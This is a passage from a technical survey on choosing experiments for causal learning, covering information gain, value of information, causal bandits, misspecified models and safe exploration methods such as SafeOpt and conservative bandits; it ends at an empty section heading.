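P(disease | do(cholesterol)) = P(disease | cholesterol, do(diet)).

The researchers can compare people who were assigned the same diet but have different cholesterol levels. One diet is enough in principle, but in practice they would need several diets to get enough people at each level.

Bareinboim and Pearl prove that, for an effect that records alone cannot identify, this works if and only if two conditions hold. Every causal path from the surrogate to the outcome must pass through the cause of interest, and the effect must be identifiable once the arrows into the surrogate are removed. If a hidden gene raised both cholesterol and the risk of heart disease, randomising diet would not be enough in this graph. If the drugs affected the risk of death in some way other than by suppressing the beats,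 the heart trial fails the first condition and could not isolate the effect of suppressing them.

The do-calculus is complete for surrogate experiments too, but not for every combination of data. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) construct a case with four measured variables and three separate sets of records, each covering only two of the variables. Those records determine the joint distribution of a pair that no set contains, yet no sequence of the rules derives it. A planner whose records are split up in this way can't conclude that it needs an experiment just because the rules don't yield an answer.

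## How should the next experiment be chosen?

A planner that needs an experiment usually has several to choose from but can run only a few. Worst-case counts are of limited use because the planner seldom assigns every graph the same probability and its data are noisy. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain.

Entropy measures the planner's uncertainty in bits:

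H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h. Entropy is zero when the planner is certain and one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the present entropy minus the average entropy that will remain afterwards:

EIG(e) = H(now) − Σ P(y | e) × H(after outcome y).

Here a hypothesis consists of a causal graph and its mechanisms, which are the rules by which each variable responds to its direct causes. The planner then works in a loop:

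1. Give each hypothesis a probability, based on records and earlier knowledge.
2. Predict the outcomes of each possible intervention under every hypothesis, and calculate its expected information gain.
3. Carry out the intervention with the highest score.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

Suppose that A and B always move together. The planner thinks it equally likely that A causes B, that B causes A, or that a hidden common cause moves both, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The planner sets A from outside and watches B, without noise. If B moves, which has probability 1/3, the planner knows that A causes B. Otherwise, two equally likely explanations remain, with one bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, and the expected gain is 0.918 bits. By symmetry, setting B and watching A has the same expected gain.

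But the planner may only want to know whether moving A moves B. It can always find out by setting A. If it sets B instead, it gets an answer only if A moves, which shows that B is the cause. If A stays still, the odds that moving A moves B are even.

| Experiment | Expected gain about the whole graph | Expected gain about whether A moves B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set A, watch B | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
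| Set B, watch A | 0.918 bits | 0.252 bits |

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, derives information gain about a model from the value of information. The two are equal if the planner's only later decision is to state a probability for each model, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. Most planners need the model for some other decision, and parts of the model may be irrelevant to it.

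### From the whole graph to one question

Early methods scored experiments by what they would reveal about the graph. In *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks*, Tong and Koller (2001) used the model learned so far to choose each experiment. In their tests, this substantially reduced the number of observations needed to find the structure. There are far too many possible graphs to list, so Murphy's *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure* (2001) samples them with a random walk that visits probable graphs more often, and uses weighted samples to estimate which intervention is best.

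In 2022, Christian Toth and colleagues proposed active Bayesian causal inference, which can score an intervention by what it would reveal about a chosen causal quantity, such as the effect of one variable on another. The planner simulates possible outcomes of the experiment, then runs further simulations for each one to estimate how that outcome would change its probabilities. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the estimated score is badly biased when there are few of these inner simulations. The method also plans only one experiment ahead.

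*Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees* (2019) shows that on tree-shaped graphs, a planner that looks only one step ahead, always choosing the most informative next intervention, can need exponentially more interventions than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues therefore score a whole sequence of experiments by

E[ log( p(z | h) / p(z) ) ],

where z is the answer to the planner's question and h is the record of all the experiments and their outcomes. The probability p(z | h) is too hard to calculate exactly, so a neural network approximates it. The approximation can't make the expected gain look larger than it is. A second network learns to choose the interventions. Both train on simulated systems, and afterwards the second network can pick each experiment almost immediately.

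In one test, the graph of a six-variable system was known, and the goal was to predict X5 and X6 after setting X3 to 10. Scoring experiments by their information about all the parameters favoured those on X1 and X2, while scoring them by their information about the prediction favoured those on X2 and X3. The network trained with the first score gained more information about the parameters but much less about the prediction. The network trained with the second score also did better than the nested simulations.

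The advantage remained when the planner was not given the graph. In simulated systems with ten variables and nonlinear effects, Zhang and colleagues found that the question-directed network predicted the effects of interest more accurately than a network trained to find the graph. On simulated gene networks modelled on those of the bacterium *E. coli*, it was no better for the first three rounds but did better after that. All these results come from simulations, and the networks were tested on the same kinds of system they had been trained on.

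A planner can also use information gain to decide what to ask an expert. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, score a question about two variables by

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the graph were known).

The subtraction matters because the expert may simply be guessing, which also makes an answer hard to predict. Both terms are then equally large, so their difference is zero and the question would not be informative. The method found the right graph with fewer questions than random questioning, provided that the model of the expert's errors was roughly right.

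### Learning from practice which experiments help

Calculating information gain requires a probability for every hypothesis. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) avoid this by training a small language model to propose interventions. The planner is given the causal graph but has to learn the mechanisms.

At each step the language model writes four proposals, such as "do(X2 = 1.3)". The program tries each one on a copy of the planner's current model and ranks them mainly by how much they reduce prediction error, with small bonuses for poorly understood variables and for variety. It then carries out the best proposal and trains the language model to prefer it to the worst one. This training uses only the ranking, which stays fairly stable, because the gains shrink about 500-fold as the planner learns and their size is therefore hard for a network to predict.

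The table gives the total squared error in the learned mechanisms. "Bayesian design" chooses the intervention with the highest expected information gain at each step. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the size of future rewards.

| Method | 5 variables: median error | 30 variables: best error in training | 30 variables: final error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 0.61 | 1.95 | 4.13 |
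| Bayesian design | 1.99 | not run | not run |
| PPO | 2.06 | not run | not run |
| Each variable in turn | 2.09 | 5.79 | 5.86 |
| Most uncertain prediction | 2.10 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
| Random | 2.21 | 5.80 | 5.85 |

In the five-variable system, ACE spent 99.8 per cent of its interventions on the two causes of the only collider, whose mechanism was hard to learn. When Cooper and Velasquez replaced the trained language model with random proposals but still picked the best of them, the mean error rose from 0.92 to 2.10. Without the bonus for variety, the program kept intervening on a single variable, and the error was 2.82.

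The result for 30 variables is much less secure. It comes from three runs, and the final errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.61. The comparison also counts only the interventions that the program finally carried out, even though testing each proposal also drew data from the true system. Cooper and Velasquez reply that these trials serve only for training, and that the simpler methods had stopped improving anyway. But a laboratory that trained ACE on real experiments would have to run all of these trials.

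### What children test

Psychologists study how children choose experiments with the blicket detector, a toy machine that lights up in response to certain objects, called blickets. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, used a virtual machine with three objects. A disjunctive machine lights up when at least one blicket is on it, and a conjunctive machine needs at least two. If we leave out cases that no test could tell apart, there are eleven possibilities, seven disjunctive and four conjunctive.

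If all eleven possibilities are equally likely, testing one object gives 0.95 bits of information on average, and testing two together gives 0.85. Testing all three gives none, because the machine lights up under every possibility. A player who only wanted to make the machine light up would always put all three on it and never find out which objects were blickets.

Kosoy and colleagues calculated that a player who always chooses the most informative next test needs 3.72 tests on average to identify the right possibility. A player who plans the whole sequence needs 3.55, the fewest possible with yes-or-no tests.

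They compared these policies with the behaviour of 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. Some children first watched a video of one machine of each type, while others saw demonstrations that did not reveal the rules. On average, the children made a new machine light up within half a minute, then went on exploring for several minutes. They made about 12 tests each. Even so, only 71 per cent of the children who had seen both rules, and 32 per cent of the others, collected enough evidence to work out which objects were blickets.

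Many of the children's tests did not help them choose among the eleven possibilities. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and about one in six tested the machine with nothing on it. Many also repeated combinations. These tests make sense for someone who suspects that order matters or that the machine works only some of the time. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering a wider range of possibilities, rather than considering only the eleven and occasionally choosing a poor test. The optimal policies needed fewer tests partly because their designers had ruled out the additional possibilities in advance.

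### When every hypothesis is wrong

Ruling out possibilities in advance saves tests only if the truth is among those that remain. Suppose the planner studying A and B doesn't consider a common cause, and gives even odds to A causing B and B causing A. When it sets A, B doesn't move, so it becomes certain that B causes A. If there is actually a common cause, setting B would expose the error, because A wouldn't move. But the planner's one remaining hypothesis predicts that A would move, so it calculates that the test would yield zero bits of information. It will discover the mistake only by accident, for example if it later sets B to move A. Zhang and colleagues' planner could make the same mistake, since it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

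A wrong model is especially harmful in experiment selection because the planner uses it both to interpret data and to decide which data to collect. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns that this can occasionally lead to catastrophic failures, in which the planner keeps running similar experiments and ends up with poor data.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for the possibility that all the named hypotheses are false. If the planner had given 5 per cent to "neither causes the other", that share would have risen to 9.5 per cent when B failed to move. Setting B would then have been expected to yield 0.45 bits of information. But to calculate this, the planner must predict what it would see if all its named hypotheses were false, which is easy with two variables but much harder with a chemical reaction.

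Other proposals change how experiments are scored. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) suggests two measures, one favouring experiments likely to reveal a failure of the model and the other favouring experiments whose results would remain useful if the model were somewhat wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) considers, for each experiment, the model error within a set limit that would make that experiment least informative, then picks the experiment that is most informative in its worst case. This method protects against errors of limited size, but it does not supply the missing explanation.

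Murphy's Model Discovery Agent uses a language model to propose new explanations and leaves all the calculations to ordinary numerical software. In the ChemBench tests, it looked for the formula that gives the speed of a simulated chemical reaction from seven settings, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. It began with three measurements, nine standard formulas and up to twelve more from the language model. It then chose each experiment by finding the settings at which the formulas disagreed most, as measured by

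V = Σ p(m) × (prediction of formula m − average prediction)².

This is a quick proxy for information gain. When the best formula fitted the data badly, the program gave the language model the errors and requested six new formulas. It fitted these to all the data, reweighted all the formulas by fit and simplicity, and dropped the weakest.

Murphy ran it three times on each of 57 reactions. After 25 measurements, its predictions for new conditions were accurate enough to pass in 78 per cent of runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, a system that combines a language model with an automated search for formulas, passed in 16 per cent.

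Two further comparisons, both after 15 measurements, help separate the value of good experiments from the value of good hypotheses. On 12 of the reactions, designed experiments led to about a third of the squared error of random ones. Across all 57, the version with the language model's formulas had about 6 per cent of the squared error of a version limited to the nine standard formulas, and its pass rate was 33 percentage points higher. Both versions always passed when the true formula was among the standard nine. The comparisons used different sets of reactions, but they suggest that having a good formula to test mattered more than choosing the experiments well.

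Murphy also had a language model predict the reaction speeds directly from the measurements, without writing a formula. Its predictions were slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those designed for the Model Discovery Agent. An experiment that best separates one planner's hypotheses may therefore be less useful to a planner that learns differently.

The Model Discovery Agent reserves no probability for formulas that nobody has proposed, so it never chooses a test to find out whether all its candidate formulas are wrong. It adds candidates only when the current ones fit its existing data badly. That check would not have helped the planner that overlooked the common cause, because "B causes A" correctly predicted that B would stay still when A moved.

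## How much of the causal model is worth learning before acting?

An experiment can have positive information gain but no value if it reduces a planner's uncertainty without helping it decide what to do. *From Answers to Policies* (2026) gives the example of a test that narrows down the possible mechanisms behind a fault but leaves the right repair unchanged.

The value of information is the expected payoff of a planner that has the information minus the expected payoff of one that lacks it. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) credits the definition to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). For a test with result s, it is

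VOI = E[ max over a of E(U | a, s) ] − max over a of E(U | a),

where a is the action and U the payoff. In the first term the planner chooses after seeing the result, and in the second it chooses without it. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if no possible result would change the best action, which is why *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) rejects findings that are merely interesting. Perfect information reveals the truth about everything that affects the payoff, so its value is an upper limit on what any test is worth. A sample, meaning a limited or noisy test, is usually worth less.

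### When a trial pays

Suppose the status quo yields a reward of 0.5 per round for T rounds. A new intervention yields 1 per round if a suspected cause is real, and the planner thinks the probability of that is 0.4. If the cause isn't real, the intervention yields 0 and does a one-time harm H. Trying the intervention for one round reveals whether the cause is real.

A planner that had to choose once, without learning, would keep the status quo, since the new intervention pays at most 0.4 a round on average. A planner that knew the truth could expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 a round. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.2 in each round in which the planner can use it, or 0.2(T − 1) after a trial in the first round. During the trial the planner expects 0.4 − 0.6H instead of 0.5, so the trial costs 0.1 + 0.6H. It pays when

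0.2(T − 1) > 0.1 + 0.6H.

This is the same as T > 1.5 + 3H, so for each extra unit of harm, the planner needs three more rounds to make up the loss. The table shows how the threshold moves when the trial or the planner's patience changes.

| Version of the trial | Pays from, if H = 0 | Pays from, if H = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full size, conclusive | 2 rounds | 32 rounds |
| One-tenth size, conclusive | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
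| Full size, right 80% of the time | 3 rounds | 63 rounds |
| One-tenth size, right 80% of the time | 2 rounds | 18 rounds |
| Full size, conclusive, each round counts 2% less than the last | 2 rounds | 50 rounds |
| Full size, conclusive, each round counts 5% less than the last | 2 rounds | Never |

A pilot on a tenth of the system costs a tenth as much and does a tenth of the harm. If its result is still conclusive, the planner can apply it to the whole system from the next round on.

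Suppose that the planner sees one result from a noisy trial and must then commit to one action for all remaining rounds. A favourable result raises the probability that the cause is real from 0.4 to 0.73, so the planner adopts the intervention. The planner adopts it correctly with probability 0.32, gaining 0.5 a round, and mistakenly with probability 0.12, losing 0.5 a round. The trial is therefore worth 0.1 a round, half as much as a conclusive one. Small pilots are often noisier than large ones, and after a misleading pilot the planner will also do the other nine-tenths of the harm. Even so, when H is 10, the small noisy pilot becomes worthwhile much sooner than the large conclusive trial.

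Discounting matters because the trial does its harm immediately, while its benefits come later. If each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the future benefits total 3.8. When H is 10, the harm is 6.1, so the trial is not worth running over any horizon.

If the result is right only 60 per cent of the time, a favourable one raises the probability to 0.5. Adopting the intervention is then no better than keeping the status quo, so the test is worthless, although it yields about 0.03 bits of information. But two independent results of this quality are together worth 0.024 a round, because the probability rises to 0.6 if both are favourable. A planner that rejects every test that would not change its decision by itself may miss a useful series of tests.

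All these figures assume the planner can return to the status quo after a failed trial, which is impossible when the harm is irreversible.

### What a known graph saves

A planner with many possible interventions can use a causal graph to avoid trying most of them. In a bandit problem, a planner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. A causal bandit is a bandit problem in which the actions are interventions on variables in a causal graph, and the planner also sees the values of the variables it did not set.

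*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) describes a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each can be high or low, and she can control at most one per season, which gives her six interventions to compare. In the paper's graph, the three factors vary independently and nothing confounds them with the yield. The average yield in seasons that happen to be wet is therefore the same as the average yield if she irrigates. If wet seasons are common, she can learn the effect of irrigation by observing them.

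Their method observes for half the rounds, then splits the other half among the interventions whose conditions rarely arose naturally. They judge it by simple regret, how far the action chosen at the end falls short of the best one. With N factors and T rounds, a method that ignores the graph cannot guarantee a simple regret below the order of √(N/T). Theirs achieves the order of √(m/T), ignoring logarithmic terms, where m is the smallest number such that at most m factors have a value that occurs less than 1/m of the time. If each of 50 factors takes its two values equally often, m is 2, and the planner needs roughly a twenty-fifth as many rounds for the same regret.

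The saving disappears if the factors never vary on their own, since m then equals N. In simulations, the method did worse than a standard one as m approached N, because it does not use the rewards seen so far to concentrate on promising actions.

The graph is also useful when there are hidden confounders, because they affect which interventions can ever be best. Suppose a disease has two equally common forms, each cured by a different drug. Nurses recognise the form by a sign that nobody records, then look up the drug on a chart. Half the charts are correct, and the other half have the drugs swapped.

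- If the planner does nothing, half the patients recover.
- If it gives everyone the same drug, half recover, whichever drug it picks.
- If it gives every nurse a correct chart, all the patients recover.
- If it fixes both the chart and the drug, half recover.

The drug is the only recorded direct cause of recovery, but a planner that sets it loses the benefit of what the nurses know. This is a medical version of an example in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024). In this example, a planner that always sets every variable it can would never find the best action, however long it experimented.

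Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, show how to find every combination of variables that could be the best to set, given the causal graph but not the strengths of the effects. The planner starts a group with the reward, here recovery. It then adds any variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group, and any variable through which the group affects the reward, until no more qualify. The form of the disease is a hidden cause of both the drug and recovery, so the drug joins the group. The chart is the only observed variable outside the group that directly affects it, so setting the chart is one candidate.

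The planner then repeats the procedure on graphs with some variables already set. Once it has set the drug, the form of the disease no longer affects the choice of drug, so the group is recovery alone, and its outside cause is the drug. Setting the drug is therefore the other candidate. Setting the drug cures only half the patients in this clinic, but it would be the best choice if one drug worked well against both forms and the other against neither. Doing nothing is never better than the best chart. If the reward shares no hidden cause with any variable that affects it, setting all its direct causes is the only candidate.

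Lee and Bareinboim tested this on a system with the same graph as the clinic and on a larger one with five variables. Every planner used Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. The table gives the number of actions each planner considered and, in brackets, its total regret.

| Actions considered | Two variables, 1,000 rounds | Five variables, 10,000 rounds |
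| --- | --- | --- |
| Only those that could be best | 4 (16) | 16 (91) |
| All except those that set redundant variables | 5 (21) | 75 (472) |
| Every combination | 9 (43) | 243 (1,469) |
| Only those that set every variable | 4 (272) | 32 (2,785) |

The planner in the last row considered fewer actions than most of the others, but it did not consider the best action in either system.

A hidden cause can also affect what the planner is inclined to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino in which unobserved factors influence both the machine a player would naturally choose and the payout. If a method ignores the player's inclination, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A better method uses the inclination as evidence about the hidden factors by learning a separate average payout for each combination of inclination and machine.

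### Learning only part of the graph

Lee and Bareinboim's planner is given the causal graph. Elahi and colleagues ask how much of the graph a planner must learn if it starts without one. It can ignore every variable that does not affect the reward. Among those that do, it must learn the arrows and detect any hidden confounder between one of them and the reward. If it misses a confounder, it may rule out the best action, and its regret then grows in proportion to T. In the clinic example, a planner that missed the hidden confounder between drug and recovery would consider only the drug, and would keep curing only half its patients.

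Confounders between other pairs of variables matter only if they change the list of candidates, and Elahi and colleagues prove exactly when they do. With ten variables that affect the reward, the planner has to test between 10 and 55 pairs, depending on the graph. It then runs a standard bandit method on the remaining candidates. The regret from learning the graph does not depend on T, and the regret from the second phase grows only as log T. Total regret is therefore sublinear, which means the average loss per round falls towards zero.

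Without a causal graph, a planner with ten two-valued variables would have 59,049 interventions to compare, since each variable can be set to either value or left alone. Learning part of the graph usually shortens this list a great deal, but in the worst case the number of candidates still grows exponentially. The learning phase can also be long. In simulations set up to detect effects as small as 0.01, runs lasted on the order of 100 million rounds, and the discovery phase took much longer than the bandit phase took to converge.

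*Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses "decision-relevant structure" to mean the parts of a graph that affect which intervention the planner should select. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) covers planners that know only the graph's Markov equivalence class, which may let them discard some interventions before running any experiment.

### When finding the causes conflicts with earning the reward

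Even the direct causes of the reward may not be worth identifying. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) proves this with a system like the following. A machine has eight switches, and the planner can set three of them in each round. Three of the eight are the causes of the reward, which averages 1 if all three are on and 0 otherwise, with noise of variance 1. The planner does not know which three. Every switch is off by default, but when switches 1, 2 and 3 are all on, the other five come on too.

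Turning on switches 1, 2 and 3 earns 1 on average whichever three switches matter, because all eight are then on. A planner that does this in every round has no regret, but it never learns which three switches cause the reward. To find out, it has to turn on a different three, such as 2, 5 and 7, and see whether the reward appears.

If switches 1, 2 and 3 are the causes, turning them on is the only action that earns anything, and each test of another set loses 1. There are 56 possible sets of three switches, so the planner has 55 others to rule out. A step in the proof shows that a planner that wants at most a 1 per cent chance of naming the wrong causes, whichever they are, must test each of these 55 sets at least 6.4 times on average. Its expected loss is therefore at least 354.

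The general theorem covers any number of switches. If the planner's chance of error falls as fast as exp(−T^α), up to constants, its regret must grow at least as fast as T^α. Testing all the sets equally often makes that chance fall exponentially in T, but regret grows in proportion to T.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues also show why a planner can often find a good action without finding the causes. Suppose the planner can set all 20 variables in a system, each with two possible values, and the reward depends on only three of them, but it doesn't know which three. There are over a million settings, but one in eight gives the three causes their best values, whatever the values of the other 17. If the planner draws 37 settings at random, the chance that none of them is optimal is below 1 per cent. It can then run a standard bandit method on those 37. When the planner can set every variable,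 the worst-case regret of this approach grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, as if the planner had known the causes from the start.

In simulations with eight variables and one cause, practical versions of their methods had less than a twentieth of the regret of a method that identifies the causes first. The margin was similar against a standard bandit method that considers every action. Some of that advantage probably comes from reusing data, since these versions use each reward as evidence about every action consistent with the observations.

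The conflict between learning and earning reward may be weaker in less artificial systems. Shahverdikondori and colleagues made their example degenerate by having the switches respond to each other without fail. Suppose instead that each of the other five switches stays off 1 per cent of the time when the first three are on. Over 10,000 rounds of the best action, the planner would see switch 7 off about 100 times. If the reward still came in those rounds, switch 7 could not be a cause, and the planner would have learned this without giving up any reward, as it does when disturbances explore a linear system.

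Their results also assume no hidden confounders and interventions that fix variables at exact values. The regret bounds describe the worst case, which includes systems where variables never change unless the planner changes them. Lattimore and colleagues' method saves nothing in those systems either, so the two papers are compatible.

### Why a changing task needs more of the model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that any agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions on its environment's variables must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however the agent was built or trained. The agent knows which intervention has occurred but cannot retrain afterwards.

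The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets each day on whether a machine will fail. If it bets on failure when someone has heated the machine, and against failure when someone has cooled it, it is treating temperature as a cause. To measure the effect, we can tell the agent that someone will disable the fault with probability r, so that the machine cannot fail, and will otherwise heat the machine. An agent that bets optimally switches sides when the chance of failure is exactly one half. If it switches at r = 0.375, then

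P(failure | do(heat)) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

With enough questions of this kind, Richens and Everitt can recover the graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret decisions after any such change.

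Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor cannot try random decisions there to see what happens. To judge the patients' risks well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, as in prediction or diagnosis. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also requires good performance under interventions on all the environment's variables, which is a demanding condition. It does not explain how an agent could acquire the model. If the agent's training data fit several graphs that call for different decisions, the agent needs experiments or further assumptions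 to do well.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act on a fixed, fully observed environment and pursue goals with up to n steps. If an agent's success rate on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices reveal each transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 with goals of 51 steps and 0.03 with goals of 501. But the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals reveal nothing useful about these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal, because it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely that action is to succeed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches much the same conclusions for agents that perform well on average but not necessarily on every goal.

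The planner with the eight switches needs only one good action because its system and goal never change. But suppose the wiring breaks, and switches 1, 2 and 3 no longer turn on the rest. If the causes are 2, 5 and 7, the planner's usual action now earns nothing. A planner that had identified the causes could turn them on in the next round, while one that hadn't would have to start searching. Similarly, the clinic can rely on correct charts without knowing that the disease has two forms, until it hires nurses who cannot read the sign.

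A possible change does not by itself justify learning the causes in advance, because the planner could wait and search for them only if the change happens. Richens and Everitt's agent cannot wait, because it must do well at once. For a planner that can wait, the answer depends on how much more the search would cost later. If it would cost ten times as much after the wiring breaks, for example because customers are then waiting, learning the causes early is worthwhile if the chance of a break is above 10 per cent. If it would cost the same, the planner does better to wait.

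## How can experiments on a live system be kept within safe limits?

An experiment can be worthwhile on average and still be unacceptable because of the damage it could do if it goes badly. For example, a drone must not crash into a wall while learning how it handles. Engineers therefore set limits that apply to every action, including those taken only to learn. This is difficult because the planner must determine which actions are safe before it has an accurate model of the system.

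Most methods limit the risk by keeping a set of possible models instead of a single best one. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a simple version. The planner picks an action from the safe set, which contains only actions that are safe under every model it still considers possible, and then removes any model that the result contradicts. As the planner rules out models, the safe set grows, so it can try more actions and learn more.

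Suppose a tank is at 60 °C and must not go above 100 °C. Each unit of heating raises its temperature by 1 to 4 degrees, so up to 10 units are safe whichever value is right. The planner applies 10 units and reads a rise of 20 degrees on a thermometer accurate to within 2 degrees, so each unit must add between 1.8 and 2.2 degrees. Once the tank has cooled to 60 °C again, the planner can safely apply up to 18 units.

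Sometimes safe experiments can't provide enough information. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies linear systems whose unknown coefficients lie in a known set. When safety is required one step ahead, its algorithm either learns the coefficients exactly or shows that no series of safe experiments could determine them.

### SafeOpt

In the tank example the planner knows the equation and lacks only one number. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced, needs no equation. It looks for the setting x with the highest result f(x), and must never try a setting whose true result is below a threshold h. It starts from a few settings known to be safe and a limit L on how fast the result can change from one setting to the next. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model of smooth functions,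 supplies a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each setting. In each round SafeOpt does the following:

1. It updates the bounds with the latest measurement.
2. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. It lists the potential maximisers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
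4. It lists the potential expanders, the safe settings where a result as good as the upper bound would certify at least one new setting.
5. It tests the setting on either list with the widest gap between its bounds.

For example, suppose a dial controls a nerve stimulator. The response must stay at 2 or above, and it changes by at most 1 per step of the dial. Tests at setting 3 show that the response there is between 4 and 5, so settings 1 to 5 are safe. At setting 5, the response could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.5. SafeOpt tests this setting because it might be better than setting 3, and because a response of 6.5 would show that all settings from 5 to 9 are safe. If the test narrows the range to between 4.5 and 5.5, the safe set extends to setting 7.

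Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and comes close to the best setting it can safely reach, which may not be the best overall. If the response falls to 1 at setting 9 and climbs to 8 at setting 16, SafeOpt will never find the higher peak, because it cannot certify that the settings in between are safe.

The expanders make SafeOpt probe. Sui and colleagues also tried a version that always picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound. It sometimes got stuck because its rule did not favor testing a mediocre setting at the edge of the safe set, even when better settings lay beyond. In tests on recorded data, including muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats, both versions very rarely chose an unsafe setting, while a standard method without the safety rule soon did.

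The guarantee depends on the bounds being right. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that earlier implementations replaced the proven bounds with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations either side of the mean. The proven bounds require an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is. In the paper's experiment, SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on one simulated function with each of three bounds.

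| Bounds used | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
| --- | --- |
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, with the norm set to a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |
| Proven formula, with the true norm | 0 |

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot at present derive a limit on the norm from what they usually know about a system. Their alternative, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. It certifies a new setting only if

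measured result − largest possible measurement error − L × distance ≥ h.

The statistical model still chooses which safe setting to test, but a bad model can only waste tests. Safety depends entirely on L and the error limit, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or a detailed simulation. They cannot simply estimate L by experiment, because those experiments would also have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm instead, deliberately overestimates it from data, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

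### Conservative bandits

Some planners can afford a bad result as long as the total loss stays small. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10 per cent behind what its present site would have earned. The planner keeps a budget, which after t rounds is

total expected reward so far − 0.9 × t × expected reward of the present site.

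If the present site earns 0.5 a round, each round of showing it adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested version might earn nothing, so trying it for one round could use up 0.45. Nine rounds of the present site therefore add enough to the budget for one round of testing. Once the planner is confident that a new version earns more than 0.45, showing that version adds to the budget too.

In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, considers the option with the highest upper confidence bound and makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget that would remain after playing it. It plays that option if the estimate is not negative, and the default otherwise. The limit adds a term to the regret that is inversely proportional to the permitted loss, so cutting that loss from 10 to 1 per cent makes the term ten times larger. The term grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds,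 and no method can do much better in the worst case. Saving up the whole budget before testing anything is much worse, because it multiplies the regret guarantee instead of adding to it.

The limit applies to expected rewards, and *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) points out that bad luck can still push actual rewards below it. The paper also lets the planner start with a reserve, so that testing can begin before the default has built up a budget. A limit on the total does not protect individuals, so a hospital could stay within it while a few patients did very badly. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The expected reward must reach the required fraction of the baseline in every round, so earlier gains cannot make up for a bad test.

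Returning to the default policy restores normal performance only if the experiment has not changed the system. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an experiment may leave the planner in a state where even the default policy does badly for some time.

### Dual-gatekeeper

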